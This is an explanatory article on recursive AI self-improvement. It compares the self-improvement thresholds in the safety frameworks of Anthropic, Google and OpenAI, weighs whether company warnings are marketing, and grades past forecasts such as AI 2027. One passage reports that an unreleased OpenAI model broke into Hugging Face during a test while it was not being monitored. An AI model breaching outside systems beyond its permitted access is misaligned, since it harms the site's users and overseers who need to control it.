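- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

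The last condition is the hardest to judge, because it requires forecasting whether a takeoff is under way. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has, though the findings are only weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

Google and OpenAI have similar thresholds, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*:

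| Company | Threshold for faster progress | Threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers |
| Google | "Substantially" faster than historical rates because of AI | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |

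Progress could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's. Google gives no number, so it has to decide for itself what counts as substantial.

Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop the research. Google recommends tighter security against theft, with the strictest level reserved for full automation. It says its requirement to reduce other risks applies to releases and risky internal uses, but not to further development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' alignment and publish reports that outsiders review.

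According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's old policy was to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

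The companies also mostly judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own red lines. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. That judgement can be badly wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. In August the company said it was rewriting its framework.

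In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proposes that governments make companies report their generation times, which would give outsiders something more specific to check. If a company cut its main training round from four months to two and gained as much from each round as before, it would progress twice as fast. Regulators could see this in the generation times without waiting for a year of test scores. They could also see whether the rounds had stopped getting shorter, in which case any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per round.

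OpenAI agrees that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and has published some figures of its own. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a person. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures help measure how much of the work AI does, but not how long each round of improvement takes.

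### Is it a sales pitch?

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said AI companies, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called its post "perfectly timed for the IPO". Salvaggio also noted that METR's heavily redacted report came out just before a share sale in which Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Garicano suspected a different commercial motive. In remarks collected by *What's Happening Now*, he said that frightened governments might ban open models, which anyone can download and run, and so remove the main threat to Anthropic's profits.

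Investors pay for the idea. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, describes Recursive, a company worth $4.65 billion. Its chief executive, Socher, dismisses stories of an AI apocalypse as science fiction, so a company can evidently sell investors on self-improvement without warning of catastrophe. The Associated Press found in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that the leading companies define the term differently, so a company that wants to sound close to a breakthrough can choose a definition that is easy to meet.

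However, the argument is decades older than these companies, and many of the people who take it most seriously now don't work for them. METR took no payment for its assessment. Some of the companies' actions are also hard to explain as marketing. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power it needs. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a lower estimate of AI's contribution than the private version did, although a higher one would probably have impressed investors more.

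The prospectus is weaker evidence because companies protect themselves by listing every risk they can think of, though the threat of lawsuits for misleading investors discourages exaggeration.

The companies clearly have a motive to talk about self-improvement. That is a good reason to give less weight to figures that only they can check, including much of the evidence for Anthropic's speed-up, but it doesn't make their claims false.

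### Dates that have come due

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they didn't. Yudkowsky's 2010 deadline for finishing a seed AI was a target rather than a forecast, but he missed it by a long way. The nanotechnology war he hoped to prevent hasn't happened either.

Vinge was more careful. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising AI for thirty years, so he gave a definite window, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on steady improvements in computer hardware. Most participants at a workshop he cited thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. In the abstract of the same paper, he set a tighter deadline, predicting that the means to create superhuman intelligence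 would exist within thirty years. By 2023, either those means did not exist or nobody had used them. The window ending in 2030 is still open, and it looks much more reasonable now than it did for most of the years since he proposed it.

*AI 2027* made far more checkable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their story. By July, newer data had raised this to about 75 percent. A year of the story takes about 18 months at the first rate and about 16 at the second.

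The individual results behind the average vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on how it is calculated. It was calculated by first averaging within each category of prediction, but counting every prediction equally would already have given 75 percent in February.

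They also judged in February that AI was speeding up research less than the story had said. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speedup was five months ahead of the story. Their forecasts also changed sharply. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, both expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027. Anyone planning around these forecasts should probably allow for another change of a few years in either direction.

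The early dates were mostly too optimistic. Such predictions are some evidence of how well people forecast the arrival of powerful AI, but much weaker evidence about the speed of a takeoff. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so nobody could see what one would do next. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date, but the following decades could still be as gradual as Hanson expects.

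*AI 2027* predicts that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the story's pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the pace of progress in 2025 may be a poor guide to the pace of a takeoff, because it depended mostly on human researchers and growing supplies of chips, whereas a takeoff would depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. A company could automate its coding two years later than in the story and still reach superintelligence three months after that.
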